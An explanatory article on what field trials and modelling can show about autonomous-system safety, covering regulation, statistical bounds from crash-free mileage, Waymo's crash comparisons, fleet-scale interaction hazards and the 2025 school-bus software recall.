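# What field trials can and cannot establish about the safety of autonomous systems, and what modelling before deployment must cover

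## What are field trials and models asked to show?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses its actions as events unfold, without a person directing each one. Driverless taxis are the best-known example. Others include drones that inspect mines, underwater vehicles that follow pipelines, and software agents that carry out tasks on a computer. Before releasing such a system, the developer has to persuade somebody, such as a regulator, an insurer or its own board, that it is safe enough. Most of the evidence comes from field trials and modelling. In a field trial, the developer operates the system in real or realistic surroundings, with or without a human supervisor, to gather evidence before wider release. In modelling, engineers describe the system and its surroundings in mathematics or software and then study how that description behaves.

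Regulators of road vehicles now want both field trials and modelling. In June 2026 a UN forum on vehicle standards adopted the first global rules for fully driverless cars. According to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026), manufacturers must demonstrate sound design and compliance with traffic law "through simulation, track testing, and real‑world trials". They must also show that their virtual test tools are credible, and keep monitoring the cars after deployment. The cars must drive at least as well as a competent human.

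### Field trials, from the test track to paying passengers

Field trials differ most in how far the public shares the risk. On a closed track the public is hardly exposed, because everyone near the vehicle is staff and a foam dummy stands in for the pedestrian stepping off the kerb. Engineers can repeat the same crossing fifty times and change one thing each time. *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, from California's Department of Motor Vehicles, requires a manufacturer to test under controlled conditions before it tests on public roads. Those conditions must imitate the intended surroundings as closely as practicable, and the manufacturer must have reasonably concluded that the vehicles are safe to operate in those surroundings.

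The next stage is testing on public roads with a safety driver, who sits in the vehicle and takes over when the automation errs. California expects the safety driver to watch both the road and the system and to be able to take control immediately. Before manufacturers can apply to test without a driver, they must complete 50,000 miles of such driving for a light vehicle or 500,000 for a heavy truck, of which up to 400,000 may come from other jurisdictions. Results from this stage reflect the vehicle and the safety driver together, so they are hard to use as a guide to the vehicle alone.

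In a driverless pilot, nobody sits at the wheel, but a person can usually advise or direct the vehicle over a network, which is called remote assistance. The California DMV distinguishes a remote assistant, who can supply information or give the car a new goal, from a remote driver, who steers and brakes in real time. During the pilot, the company must continuously monitor the vehicle and its communication link. Members of the public may ride, but the company may not charge them.

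The last stage is a monitored commercial service with paying passengers. This is no longer testing in law, since California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* defines deployment as operation on public roads outside an authorised testing programme. But the service still produces evidence, which the company will cite when it wants more cars or more streets, so each size of fleet works as a field trial for the next. The authorities treat it somewhat that way too. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) lists the data that companies must report, including miles travelled, collisions, hard braking, system failures and "immobilizations", where a car stops in a traffic lane and cannot continue by itself. The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operating weather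 if this is necessary for public safety.

California requires a modest number of miles before a light driverless vehicle can enter commercial service. The minimum across all stages is 100,000 miles, according to the legal site Inside Global Tech.

### What a model is

A model is a simplified description of the system and its surroundings from which somebody can calculate what would happen. The simplest kind is an equation. A braking car needs a distance of

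d = vt + v²/(2a)

where v is its speed, t the delay before the brakes act and a the rate at which it slows. Take a car at 30 miles per hour (13.4 metres per second) with a delay of half a second. If it slows by 7 metres per second each second, as it might on a dry road, it stops in about 20 metres. If a wet road cuts that rate to 4, it needs about 29. So a person who steps out 25 metres ahead is safe in the dry and not in the wet, and nobody had to step out to establish this.

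A state machine lists the conditions a system can be in and the rules for moving between them. A robotaxi might be driving, waiting, asking for help or stopped. In model checking, a computer follows every sequence the rules permit and looks for bad ones, such as one in which the car waits for an assistant's instruction while the assistant waits for the car's camera picture. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of model checking on a household robot whose movements, speech and lights follow groups of high-level rules. The researchers checked properties of the robot's decision-making and provided checks for new behaviours that users entered.

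The third form is a simulation, a software world that moves forward in small steps of time. In a closed-loop simulation, the system and the other simulated agents react to each other at every step. In a replayed recording, by contrast, the other cars follow their recorded paths even if the car under test does something new, and they may drive straight through it. One team in the report by Farrell and colleagues studied a drone for inspecting underground mines, where satellite positioning does not work and the drone may lose its signal. The hazards included collision, fire and explosion. The team combined laboratory experiments with a simulator that included the mine, the drone's controls and obstacles such as people.

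Engineers use models when a field trial would be too dangerous, such as cutting a drone's signal beside a miner, or too expensive. They also use them when a situation is too rare to wait for, or involves something that does not exist yet, such as a fleet of a thousand cars. The US Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) adds a reason specific to machine learning. When engineers cannot inspect how a component reaches its decisions, they do not know how it will perform in scenarios they have not tested, so they need to test many more scenarios than a range or a road can supply. The guidebook recommends extensive modelling and simulation, among other methods.

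But a model contains only what somebody put into it. In another project that Farrell and colleagues describe, engineers tested a robotic arm for grasping space debris both in simulation and on a physical testbed. Their monitoring software could catch faults they had planted. The testbed also exposed hardware limits affecting requirements that had looked satisfactory in simulation.

### The surroundings, the rules and the argument

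The operating context consists of all the places, conditions, other road users, infrastructure and organisations among which the system works. The operational design domain, or ODD, is the part of that context for which the developer says it designed the system. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, defines an ODD to cover restrictions on environment, geography and time of day, as well as traffic or road features that must be present or absent. For example, a robot lawnmower's manual may specify a dry, fenced lawn with a gentle slope as its ODD. A neighbour's child who climbs the fence to fetch a ball is part of the operating context, whether or not the manual mentions children.

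Exposure is the amount of operation, in miles, hours or encounters, over which an event could have occurred. Someone who has driven for thirty years in a town without snow has a lot of exposure to traffic but none to ice. The choice of unit matters because a million miles may contain ten thousand encounters with cyclists and only two with a burst water main.

A protocol is the set of rules by which vehicles, people and control centres exchange messages, yield, hand over control and respond to failures. At a four-way stop, for example, whoever arrives first goes first. Under California's new emergency rule, an emergency official sends a message identifying an area, and the company then has two minutes to direct its fleet to leave or avoid it. The area stays closed for as long as the official specifies. If the message doesn't get through, a car can end up in the wrong place even if it drives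 flawlessly.

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated context. A school planning a swimming trip makes a small one when it points to the lifeguards' certificates, the number of adults and the depth of the pool. That argument would not cover a swim in the sea. Applicants in California must describe a safety case to the DMV, and the description may include the vehicles' interactions with other road users and infrastructure, the likely fleet size and the likely hazards. The UN rules also rest on a safety case, as Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) explains.

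### Interaction hazards

An interaction hazard is a danger that arises from how the system and others respond to each other, even if each works as designed. A harmless version occurs when two people meet in a corridor, step aside to the same side, and then both correct themselves in the same direction. Neither has done anything wrong, and each would have passed a chair without trouble.

Safety engineering has traditionally concentrated on malfunctions, but European law now also covers hazards that arise without any system fault. The European Commission calls the first concern functional safety and the second operational safety. Operational safety includes missed detections, fog and glare, and foreseeable misuse or errors by occupants and other road users. These cover much of what can go wrong between a car and the road users around it. But a list of errors and disturbances can miss a case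 in which two reasonable behaviours combine badly, as in the corridor, where nobody made an error.

Interaction hazards involving people come from people's expectations and habits. For example, a robotaxi may brake for an amber light, as its designers intended, while the driver behind accelerates, expecting it to go through. Or pedestrians may learn over some months that robotaxis always stop, and begin to step out closer to them than they would to a car with a human driver.

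When two automated systems interact, each may follow its own rules with no expectation of how the other will behave. Suppose two driverless cars meet on a street that parked vehicles have narrowed to one lane. Both give way, wait for the same length of time, move forward, detect each other and give way again. Two human drivers would settle this with a wave, but the cars could keep repeating the cycle and delay an ambulance behind them.

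Vehicles that never meet can still affect one another through shared infrastructure and organisations. If the traffic lights fail across a district, a hundred robotaxis may request remote assistance within a minute. The assistants answer in order, as instructed, while the cars at the back of the queue wait in traffic lanes, perhaps in front of a fire station.

That last case also involves a common-cause failure, in which several units fail together because they share software, data, a network or a situation. A faulty map update that halts a hundred cars at once is a common-cause failure even on empty roads. It becomes an interaction hazard when other traffic has to respond to the halted cars.

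### Rate claims and hazard claims

"The system is safe" can mean at least two things. A rate claim means that harmful events happen less often than a stated frequency, for example that robotaxis injure fewer people per mile than human drivers do. A hazard claim means that a particular dangerous behaviour is gone or adequately controlled, for example that robotaxis stop for school buses letting children off.

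A system can satisfy either claim and fail the other. Suppose that human drivers would cause 40 injury crashes over a certain distance, and that robotaxis cause 15 over the same distance on the same streets. The rate claim is true, but if the car drove past a stopped school bus in five of those 15 crashes, the hazard claim is false. Now suppose that the company fixes the fault and shows that its cars stop for every school bus, but the new software makes them brake so abruptly elsewhere that rear-end collisions raise the total to 50. The hazard claim is now true, but the rate claim is false.

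The two claims also require different evidence. A rate claim requires a count of events, a fair comparison and enough exposure, and the amount of exposure needed can be calculated. A hazard claim requires knowing what triggers the behaviour and what prevents it. Uneventful miles help only if the trigger occurred during them.

Official wording does not always make clear which claim a developer has to support. The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations, which is close to a rate claim. California's regulations also use the phrase "unreasonable risk" but, according to Inside Global Tech, do not define it. The UN standard of the competent human driver could mean that the cars crash no more often than competent drivers do, or that they never do anything a competent driver would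 not do. A fleet might well pass on the first reading and fail on the second.

### A robotaxi service with 50 cars, then 1,000

To illustrate these distinctions, suppose a company runs a field trial of 50 robotaxis in one city and completes 1 million miles, an average of 20,000 miles per car. It then deploys 1,000 cars in the same city. These invented figures are fairly generous to the developer, since 1 million miles is ten times the Californian minimum.

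The streets, the ODD and the cars' shared software stay the same, but the fleet is twenty times larger. If each car drives as much per day as before, the company covers another million miles in a twentieth of the time the trial took. The number of pairs of its cars that could meet in a narrow street rises from 1,225 to 499,500. The mobile network, the remote-assistance centre and the fire service have twenty times as many cars to deal with.

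The company makes two claims about the fleet of 1,000 cars. The first is a rate claim, that the cars cause fewer injury crashes per mile than the city's human drivers. The second is a hazard claim, that they do not obstruct emergency vehicles. The trial record comes from 50 cars.

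## How much safety can accident-free miles prove?

Suppose the 50 trial cars complete their million miles without a crash of any kind. Even a mediocre car can go a long way without crashing, so before the company can conclude that its cars crash less often than human drivers do, it has to work out how likely such a record would be if the cars were no safer.

### The bound from a clean record

Let r be the true crash rate per mile, and assume that every mile carries the same small risk, regardless of what happened in the miles before it. The chance of completing one mile without a crash is 1 − r, and the chance of completing n miles is

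(1 − r)^n ≈ e^(−rn).

The larger r is, the less likely a clean record becomes. Statisticians usually rule out the values of r at which a clean record would turn up less than 5% of the time. The highest rate that survives is the one for which e^(−rn) = 0.05, so

r = −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3.0/n.

After a million crash-free miles, the company can therefore claim with 95% confidence that its cars crash fewer than 3.0 times per million miles. This means that if the true rate were above 3.0, at most one such trial in twenty would be crash-free. It does not mean there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 3.0, because that probability also depends on what there was reason to believe about the cars before the trial.

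A fleet whose crash rate equalled the bound would average three crashes over the same distance. So a clean record becomes persuasive once human drivers would have had about three of the events in question over that distance, whether those are minor collisions or deaths.

The robotaxi company Waymo puts the national rate for 2022 at 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles, counting only police-reported crashes. A million miles without a crash are just enough to show a rate lower than that. The same records also give a rate of 1.9 crashes per million miles, which is too low for a trial of that length to beat. The two figures differ because a collision between two cars is one crash but two crashed vehicles. A robotaxi company counts a crash whenever one of its own cars is in it, so the fair comparison is with the crashed-vehicle rate.

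Even a car that is safer than a human driver would often crash at least once in a million miles. If its true rate were 1 crash per million miles, less than a third of the human rate, it would have a 37% chance (e^(−1)) of driving a million miles without a crash. Victor, Kusano and colleagues examined a million miles that Waymo's cars had driven with nobody at the wheel. The cars had 20 contacts with other vehicles or objects, nine of which caused no damage. Two were serious enough to compare with a national sample of police-reported crashes in which at least one vehicle needed towing. With two such crashes instead of none, the 95% upper bound on their rate rises from 3.0 to 6.3 per million miles. Nobody reported an injury, so the bound for injuries stays at 3.0.

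The invented company's claim is about its rate of injury crashes, and whether 3.0 per million miles is good enough depends on the city. Waymo's human benchmarks cover the areas where its cars drive and include a correction for injury crashes that were never reported to the police. They range from 1.95 vehicles in injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. A million miles without an injury crash would support the claim in San Francisco, but the company would need about 1.5 million in Phoenix.

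A million miles of driving prove almost nothing about the risk of death. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, gives the American rate for human drivers as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. A million miles without a death give an upper bound of 300 deaths per 100 million miles, about 275 times the human rate. A fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to bring the bound down to that rate.

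### How many miles would be enough?

When Kalra and Paddock were writing, Google's fleet looked much like the one in the running example. Its 55 vehicles had driven about 1.3 million miles in autonomous mode and had been in 11 crashes. Other researchers had already compared that record with human driving, but there were too few miles for them to draw any conclusion about injuries or deaths.

Kalra and Paddock calculated how many miles a fleet would have to drive to show that it is no worse than human drivers if it has no failures, to measure its failure rate to within 20%, and to show that it is 20% better than human drivers. All the figures assume 95% confidence, and those for the 20% improvement also assume an 80% chance of detecting the improvement if it is real.

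| What the fleet has to show | Deaths (1.09 per 100 million miles) | Reported injuries (77 per 100 million) | Reported crashes (190 per 100 million) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No worse than human drivers, with a clean record | 275 million miles | 3.9 million miles | 1.6 million miles |
| Its own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion miles | 125 million miles | 51 million miles |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion miles | 161 million miles | 65 million miles |

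A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover 275 million miles and about 500 years to cover 11 billion.

The 11 billion comes from the formula

n = λ × (z/(H − λ))²

where H is the human rate, λ is the fleet's rate and z is 2.49, a number set by the chosen confidence and chance of detection. The gap between the two rates is squared in the denominator, so halving the gap roughly quadruples the miles. The counts make the reason clearer. Over 11 billion miles, human drivers would have about 124 deaths and a fleet that is 20% safer would have about 99. Counts of rare, independent events scatter by roughly their square root, here about 10, so a gap of 25 stands out. Over 1 billion miles the counts would be 11 and 9, with a scatter of 3, and luck could easily hide or reverse the difference. For a 5% improvement, Kalra and Paddock arrive at 215 billion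 miles, a requirement they call "almost ludicrous".

Large improvements take far fewer miles to demonstrate. If robotaxis caused 80% fewer injuries than people do, about 8 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer, compared with 161 million for a 20% improvement. (The formula is unreliable when the expected counts are this small, so the 8 million comes from exact probabilities.) Kalra and Paddock's conclusion that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" therefore holds firmly for deaths, but for injuries it depends on how much safer the cars are.

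### The same problem in aircraft software

Engineers who assess aircraft software faced the same calculation decades earlier, with a stricter target. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites a common requirement for airliners of fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. The paper points out that this still leaves about a one in ten chance of such a failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years.

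In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test software with an assumed one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Such software would run for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. Running one copy until it failed would take more than a million years on average, and running 10,000 copies at once until one failed would still take 114 years.

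Reliability growth models predict how reliable software will become by extending the trend in its improvement as engineers remove faults. They may not let engineers avoid the wait, because the last faults can take too long to find. Butler and Finelli tried one on a program from an earlier experiment, whose probability of failing on a given input had dropped from 98% after one correction to under 0.1% after six. If the trend continued, the program would be good enough after 23 corrections, but by then failures would be so rare that finding the 23rd fault would take about 340,000 years.

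Littlewood and Strigini explain that faults become so hard to find because engineers first find and remove the ones that cause frequent failures, leaving those that hardly ever cause any. During testing of one command and control system, the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold between the 40th failure and the 130th, while the total testing time rose almost twelvefold. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each produced an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

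Road vehicles have an easier standard to meet, because human drivers kill people far more often than airliner software is allowed to fail. At 25 miles per hour, the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles is about 270 deaths per billion hours. A large enough fleet of cars can drive enough hours to be tested against that rate, but no realistic fleet of aircraft could fly enough hours to test the airliner requirement.

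### Giving credit for evidence from before the trial

The zero-event bound leaves out anything the engineers knew about the car before the trial. Bayesian statistics can include that knowledge. An assessor starts with a degree of belief, called a prior, and revises it as evidence arrives. But with few or no failures in the record, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for its convenient mathematical form may contain assumptions that nobody has justified.

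*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) develops conservative Bayesian inference for autonomous vehicles. The assessor states only a limited belief, such as being 90% confident that the car is at least 100 times safer than a human driver. Many priors fit that belief, and the assessor uses the one least favourable to the car.

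When the record is clean, the least favourable prior comes down to two possibilities. Either the car is exactly 100 times safer than a human driver, with a probability of 90%, or it is very slightly worse than one, with a probability of 10%. The odds at the start are 9 to 1 in the car's favour. To be 95% sure that the car is at least as safe as a person, the assessor needs odds of 19 to 1. A record of n miles without a death multiplies the odds by

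e^((p − ε)n)

where p is the human death rate and ε is the target rate, 100 times lower. The odds have to grow by a factor of 19/9, or about 2.1, and this takes 69 million miles. That is a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock calculated. But if the assessor is only 10% confident beforehand, the odds start at 1 to 9 and have to grow 171-fold, which takes 476 million miles.

The assessor's confidence matters much more than how ambitious the target is. An assessor who is 90% confident that the car is only five times safer than a human driver would need about 86 million death-free miles, not many more than 69 million.

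To justify 90% confidence before the trial, Zhao and colleagues suggest a separate safety subsystem that can bring the car to a safe stop, does not rely on machine learning and is simple enough for engineers to verify by conventional methods. Simulation could also help. Waymo, for instance, reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and simulated its software in them. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the road user who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the one who had to respond. This is the right kind of evidence, but its strength depends on how far the simulation can be trusted. Zhao and colleagues describe supporting strong enough prior beliefs as an unsolved problem.

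Under this method, a million miles without a death would raise the invented company's confidence that its cars are at least as safe as human drivers from 90% to only 90.1%. Almost all of that confidence would come from work done before the trial.

With the same strong prior, a single death raises the mileage needed to show parity with human drivers from 69 million to about 1.6 billion miles, according to Zhao and colleagues' formula. The increase is so large because the death changes which prior is least favourable. Under the new prior, if the car is good at all, it is nearly perfect, and a nearly perfect car would hardly ever have been in a fatal crash.

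The method is more useful when the safety target is modest. Zhao and colleagues also consider a robot that inspects offshore rigs and is allowed to fail once in 1,000 miles. With a strong prior, the method requires fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles. The classical method requires two to three times as many, though a developer could drive either distance.

### What the arithmetic takes for granted

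All of these calculations assume that the car stays the same throughout the trial, but developers keep updating the software. If the company releases ten versions during its trial and each drives 100,000 miles, the final version has a clean record of only 100,000 miles, and its bound is 30 crashes per million miles, not 3.0. Each version is often better than the last, but Littlewood and Strigini warn that a correction can introduce a new fault and that there is no limit to how much worse this could make the system. A change to something like the seat heating is no reason to discard a million miles. To keep those miles, though, the company has to argue, using evidence from the design, that the change could not have affected the driving.

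Growth models don't remove this difficulty. Zhao and colleagues fitted several to 51 months of Waymo's test data, which contained 528 disengagements, when a safety driver took over from the automation. The better models predicted a median of about 7,000 to 8,000 miles to the next disengagement. The researchers consider such forecasts useful for planning tests but reject them as evidence about rare, serious failures, because if the latest update had made the car much worse, the forecasts would not change until the next failure.

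The trial miles also have to resemble those the fleet will drive later. If the trial cars covered only 50,000 of their million miles at night, a clean record gives an upper bound of 60 crashes per million miles for night driving. In 1993, Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to predict a program's reliability in one environment from tests in another. A developer can reduce the problem by choosing trial routes and hours that match the planned service, but some conditions, such as the invented company's cars driving as a fleet of 1,000, exist only after deployment.

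Some dangers arise only in particular encounters, so the upper bound on the failure probability has to be calculated separately for each type of encounter. A clean record over ten thousand encounters with cyclists shows, with 95% confidence, that the cars fail in fewer than about 0.03% of them. At the same confidence, a clean record over two burst water mains is consistent with a failure probability of up to 78%. These bounds also assume that the encounters are independent, which is the assumption whose failure is hardest to notice. Common-cause failures violate it. If one faulty update can stop every car at once, 50 cars driving under it provide much less evidence than 50 separate tests.

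Finally, the human benchmark has to be fair. Minor human crashes often go unreported, while robotaxi companies have had to report even slight scrapes. According to Waymo (2023), only 21% of the crashes it had reported to the federal road-safety regulator had led to a police report. Comparing the company's full list with police records of human crashes therefore makes the robotaxis look far worse than they are. The benchmark also changes over time. The American death rate fell from 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994 to 1.09 in 2013, and Kalra and Paddock note that continuing improvements in vehicle design could lower it further.

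### What large fleets have shown

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. The company compares their crashes, regardless of fault, with those that human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas. Its published percentages and differences imply roughly these counts:

| Outcome | Expected with human drivers | Waymo's cars | Reduction |
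| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Crash in which an airbag deployed | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Crash with a serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |

Three serious crashes is a small number, and Waymo may have been lucky. But the same reasoning that gave the zero-event bound puts the underlying average at no more than about 7.8, which is still 87% below 58. The reduction has also changed little since Waymo reported 92% at 170 million miles.

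For injuries of any severity, a reduction was fairly clear much earlier. Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 0.41 injury crashes per million miles over 7.14 million driverless miles up to October 2023, against a human benchmark of 2.80. That 85% reduction is large enough to detect in a few million miles.

Waymo reports 100% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in both Los Angeles and Atlanta, but the evidence is much stronger in Los Angeles. Human drivers would have had about ten serious crashes over the 67 million miles that Waymo's cars drove there, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about one time in 20,000. In Atlanta, human drivers would have had about two over 8.6 million miles, and a fleet with the same crash rate would have had none about one time in seven.

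These are the company's own comparisons, although it publishes the data behind them and its methods have passed peer review. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, made a separate comparison, described in *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026). Its researchers took crash reports that several companies had filed from 2021 to 2024 and removed duplicates and incidents that were not really crashes. Of the remaining 736, they kept only the 22% that they judged an ordinary driver would probably have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 of these crashes in about 50 million driverless miles, 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had. For injury crashes the reduction was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure.

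The IIHS results varied between cities. The reduction was 76% in Phoenix but only 35% in San Francisco, and in Austin, where the sample was small, Waymo's rate was 4% higher than the human rate. Only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage, so the researchers could not calculate rates for any other company, and the evidence that robotaxis injure fewer people per mile applies only to Waymo's.

ArenaEV's *Autonomous EVs outperform human drivers according to Waymo safety data* questions the benchmark, since the average human driver's car may be very old and some of the advantage could come from newer vehicles. The same article quotes Carol Flannagan of the University of Michigan, who considers the mileage sufficient for a direct comparison and finds the consistency across cities reassuring. Waymo reports that, in a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, its cars had 92% fewer bodily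 injury claims than the overall population of vehicles and 90% fewer than vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021. The age of the cars therefore seems to explain very little of the advantage, though Waymo itself carried out the study with the reinsurer Swiss Re.

The correction for unreported crashes is also open to dispute. Waymo uses a national estimate that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes are not reported to the police, and it acknowledges that this estimate may not fit each city. Without the correction, the human benchmark would fall from 3.77 injury crashes per million miles to about 2.6, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74% lower.

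The comparison's omissions are a more serious limitation. It covers only surface streets, because Waymo has driven too few freeway miles for a separate comparison. None of the cities gets much snow. Waymo adjusts the benchmark for location but lacks the human mileage data to adjust for time of day. Good averages on city streets also don't rule out particular hazards elsewhere. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* describes an order that followed incidents involving construction zones and a police vehicle.

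### Deaths, and evidence that comes only after release

Waymo's 271.3 million miles are just short of Kalra and Paddock's 275 million, but passing that mark would not settle the question of deaths. The 275 million applies only to a record without a death. One fatal crash, whoever caused it, would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles, and two would raise it to about 580 million. The figure is also based on a national death rate that includes freeways. Waymo says it does not yet have enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and it reports them together with serious injuries.

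If robotaxis prevent deaths as well as they prevent injuries, we may know fairly soon whether they kill fewer people than human drivers do. About 580 million miles would probably be enough to show an improvement if they reduced deaths by 80% relative to the national rate. At the 4 million miles a week that Waymo reported when it reached 170 million miles, this would take another year and a half. If the true reduction were only 20%, it would take 11 billion miles, or about 50 years at the same pace.

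No developer could have collected this evidence before deployment. Even driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, the invented company's 50 trial cars would need about 25 years to cover 271 million miles. Its 1,000 deployed cars could do it in about 15 months. Waymo therefore uses crash statistics to check safety after deployment, and relies on a safety case when deciding whether to release a new version. If a regulator required 275 million death-free miles before allowing a commercial service, the cars would have to drive those miles among the public, and about three people would die in that time if the cars were only as safe as human drivers.

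## Which hazards can a field trial miss?

The hypothetical company could extend its trial from 1 million miles to 10 million and still learn little about some hazards, because the situations that cause them hardly ever arise with 50 cars in a city. Other hazards depend on software that engineers have not yet written, roads the cars have not yet driven on, or habits people have not yet formed.

### Meetings between the company's own cars

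A standoff in a narrow street, where two robotaxis keep giving way to each other, requires two of the company's cars in the same place at the same time. A fleet of N cars contains

N(N − 1)/2

possible pairs, because each car can meet N − 1 others and this counts every pair twice. This gives the 1,225 pairs of the trial and the 499,500 of the full fleet, about 408 times as many. Each car has 999 possible partners instead of 49.

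Suppose each car drives 100 miles a day, so the trial takes 200 days, and any two cars meet in a narrow street once every 200 days on average. The trial then contains about 1,225 meetings, while the full fleet has about 2,500 every day. If one meeting in 2,000 ends in a standoff, the trial has a 54% chance of finishing without one, although the full fleet would average more than one a day.

The zero-event bound applies to meetings as well as miles. After 1,225 meetings without a standoff, the company can claim with 95% confidence that fewer than about 1 in 400 meetings will end in one. At 2,500 meetings a day, there could still be up to about six standoffs a day.

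The risk per mile also changes, although the cars and streets stay the same. Cars meet 1,225 times per million miles in the trial and about 25,000 times per million miles in deployment. Situations that need three cars, such as two that face each other and a third that blocks the way back, increase more steeply, because the number of possible trios rises from 19,600 to about 166 million, or roughly 8,500-fold.

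These figures assume that all the cars roam the whole city and any two are equally likely to meet. If the company divided the city into 20 zones, each with 50 cars that never left it, only 24,500 pairs could meet and each car would still have 49 partners. Real cars also gather at stations, stadiums and depots, where they meet far more often than on an average street. The company could confine its 50 trial cars to a twentieth of the city, so that they met about as often per mile as the full fleet will, but the trial would then cover only those streets.

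A fleet of 1,000 is realistic, since Waymo has more than that in Los Angeles alone, according to the Los Angeles Times. Accidents involving its cars there tripled in 2025 as the company added vehicles, but its crash rate per million miles is falling. If encounters between robotaxis were a major cause of crashes, the rate would probably have risen as their numbers grew. The falling rate is little evidence about standoffs, though, because crash data don't include cases where two cars block a street without touching.

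A crash involving two robotaxis may also have nothing to do with how they respond to each other. On 16 November 2026, four vehicles, two of them Waymo's, crashed near downtown Phoenix. Three people went to hospital, one with life-threatening injuries. Fox 10 Phoenix's *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* reports Waymo's account that a truck doing more than 80 miles per hour hit one of its cars at a traffic light and pushed it into the other. *Video shows crash with 2 Waymos in Arizona that injured 3* reports that surveillance video shows a fast vehicle hitting Waymo cars stopped at the intersection. Police say that speed appeared to be a factor, but they are still investigating the cause.

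### One fault in every car

All the cars run the same software, so they can all fail for the same reason on the same day. Suppose each car has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of stopping in a traffic lane and needing a recovery crew. If the cars stop independently, the trial will have about ten stops in 200 days, and the company will learn how well its crews cope. The full fleet will have about one stop a day.

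Now suppose the only cause is a faulty map update, which comes once in 1,000 days on average and stops every car at once. Each car's daily chance of stopping is the same as before, but there is now an 82% chance that no car stops during the trial, and the first faulty update after deployment leaves 1,000 cars standing in traffic. The trigger can also come from outside the company. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*, for example, mentions that Waymo's cars shut down during a power outage in San Francisco.

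A smaller common-cause failure occurred in Phoenix in December 2023, when two Waymo cars hit the same pickup truck within minutes of each other. The Russian technology site Ferra.ru describes the crashes in *Самоуправляемые автомобили Waymo дважды столкнулись с одним и тем же грузовиком*. A tow truck was pulling the pickup, and the first car's software misjudged the pickup's path. The tow truck drove on before a second Waymo hit both it and the pickup. Nobody was hurt, and Waymo had updated the software across its fleet by 12 January.

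### The school-bus fault and its repair

In 2025 a software update introduced a fault into Waymo's whole driverless fleet. Cars that had stopped for a school bus sometimes drove on while the bus's red lights were still flashing or its stop arm was out. Waymo explained the cause in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety regulator.

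The software already had a feature that kept the cars from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses, and it had not caused the problem before the release of 20 August 2025. That release changed how the software predicted other road users' behaviour. With the new predictions, the software could classify a car waiting for a school bus as obstructing it, and the car would then move off to clear the road. The danger came from how the software combined two sensible rules, waiting for the bus and keeping out of its way.

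Waymo's cars passed 100 million miles in July, according to NHTSA, but none of those miles tested the new release, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September. The cars were then driving about 2 million miles a week. Waymo attributes 12 traffic citations to the fault in that release, all between 25 September and 14 November, or about 0.8 per million miles. At that rate, a million-mile trial of the release would have had a 44% chance of ending without a citation.

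Waymo installed a software fix in all the affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November and filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on 10 December. It believed the cars now did better than human drivers in these situations, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 23 incidents by late January, including some after the recall.

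One of the later incidents had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus in Austin and sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out.

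Five other passenger vehicles passed the same bus, so Waymo's cars may well have done this less often than human drivers. But the school district wanted Waymo's cars to stop doing it altogether.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles because most of the school bus incidents it had identified came after the repair. NHTSA will examine whether the repair was adequate and what caused the later incidents. In Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*, Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. A recall query does not establish that the repair failed, and NHTSA is keeping the total number of incidents confidential, as the Bot Mutiny blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026) points out.

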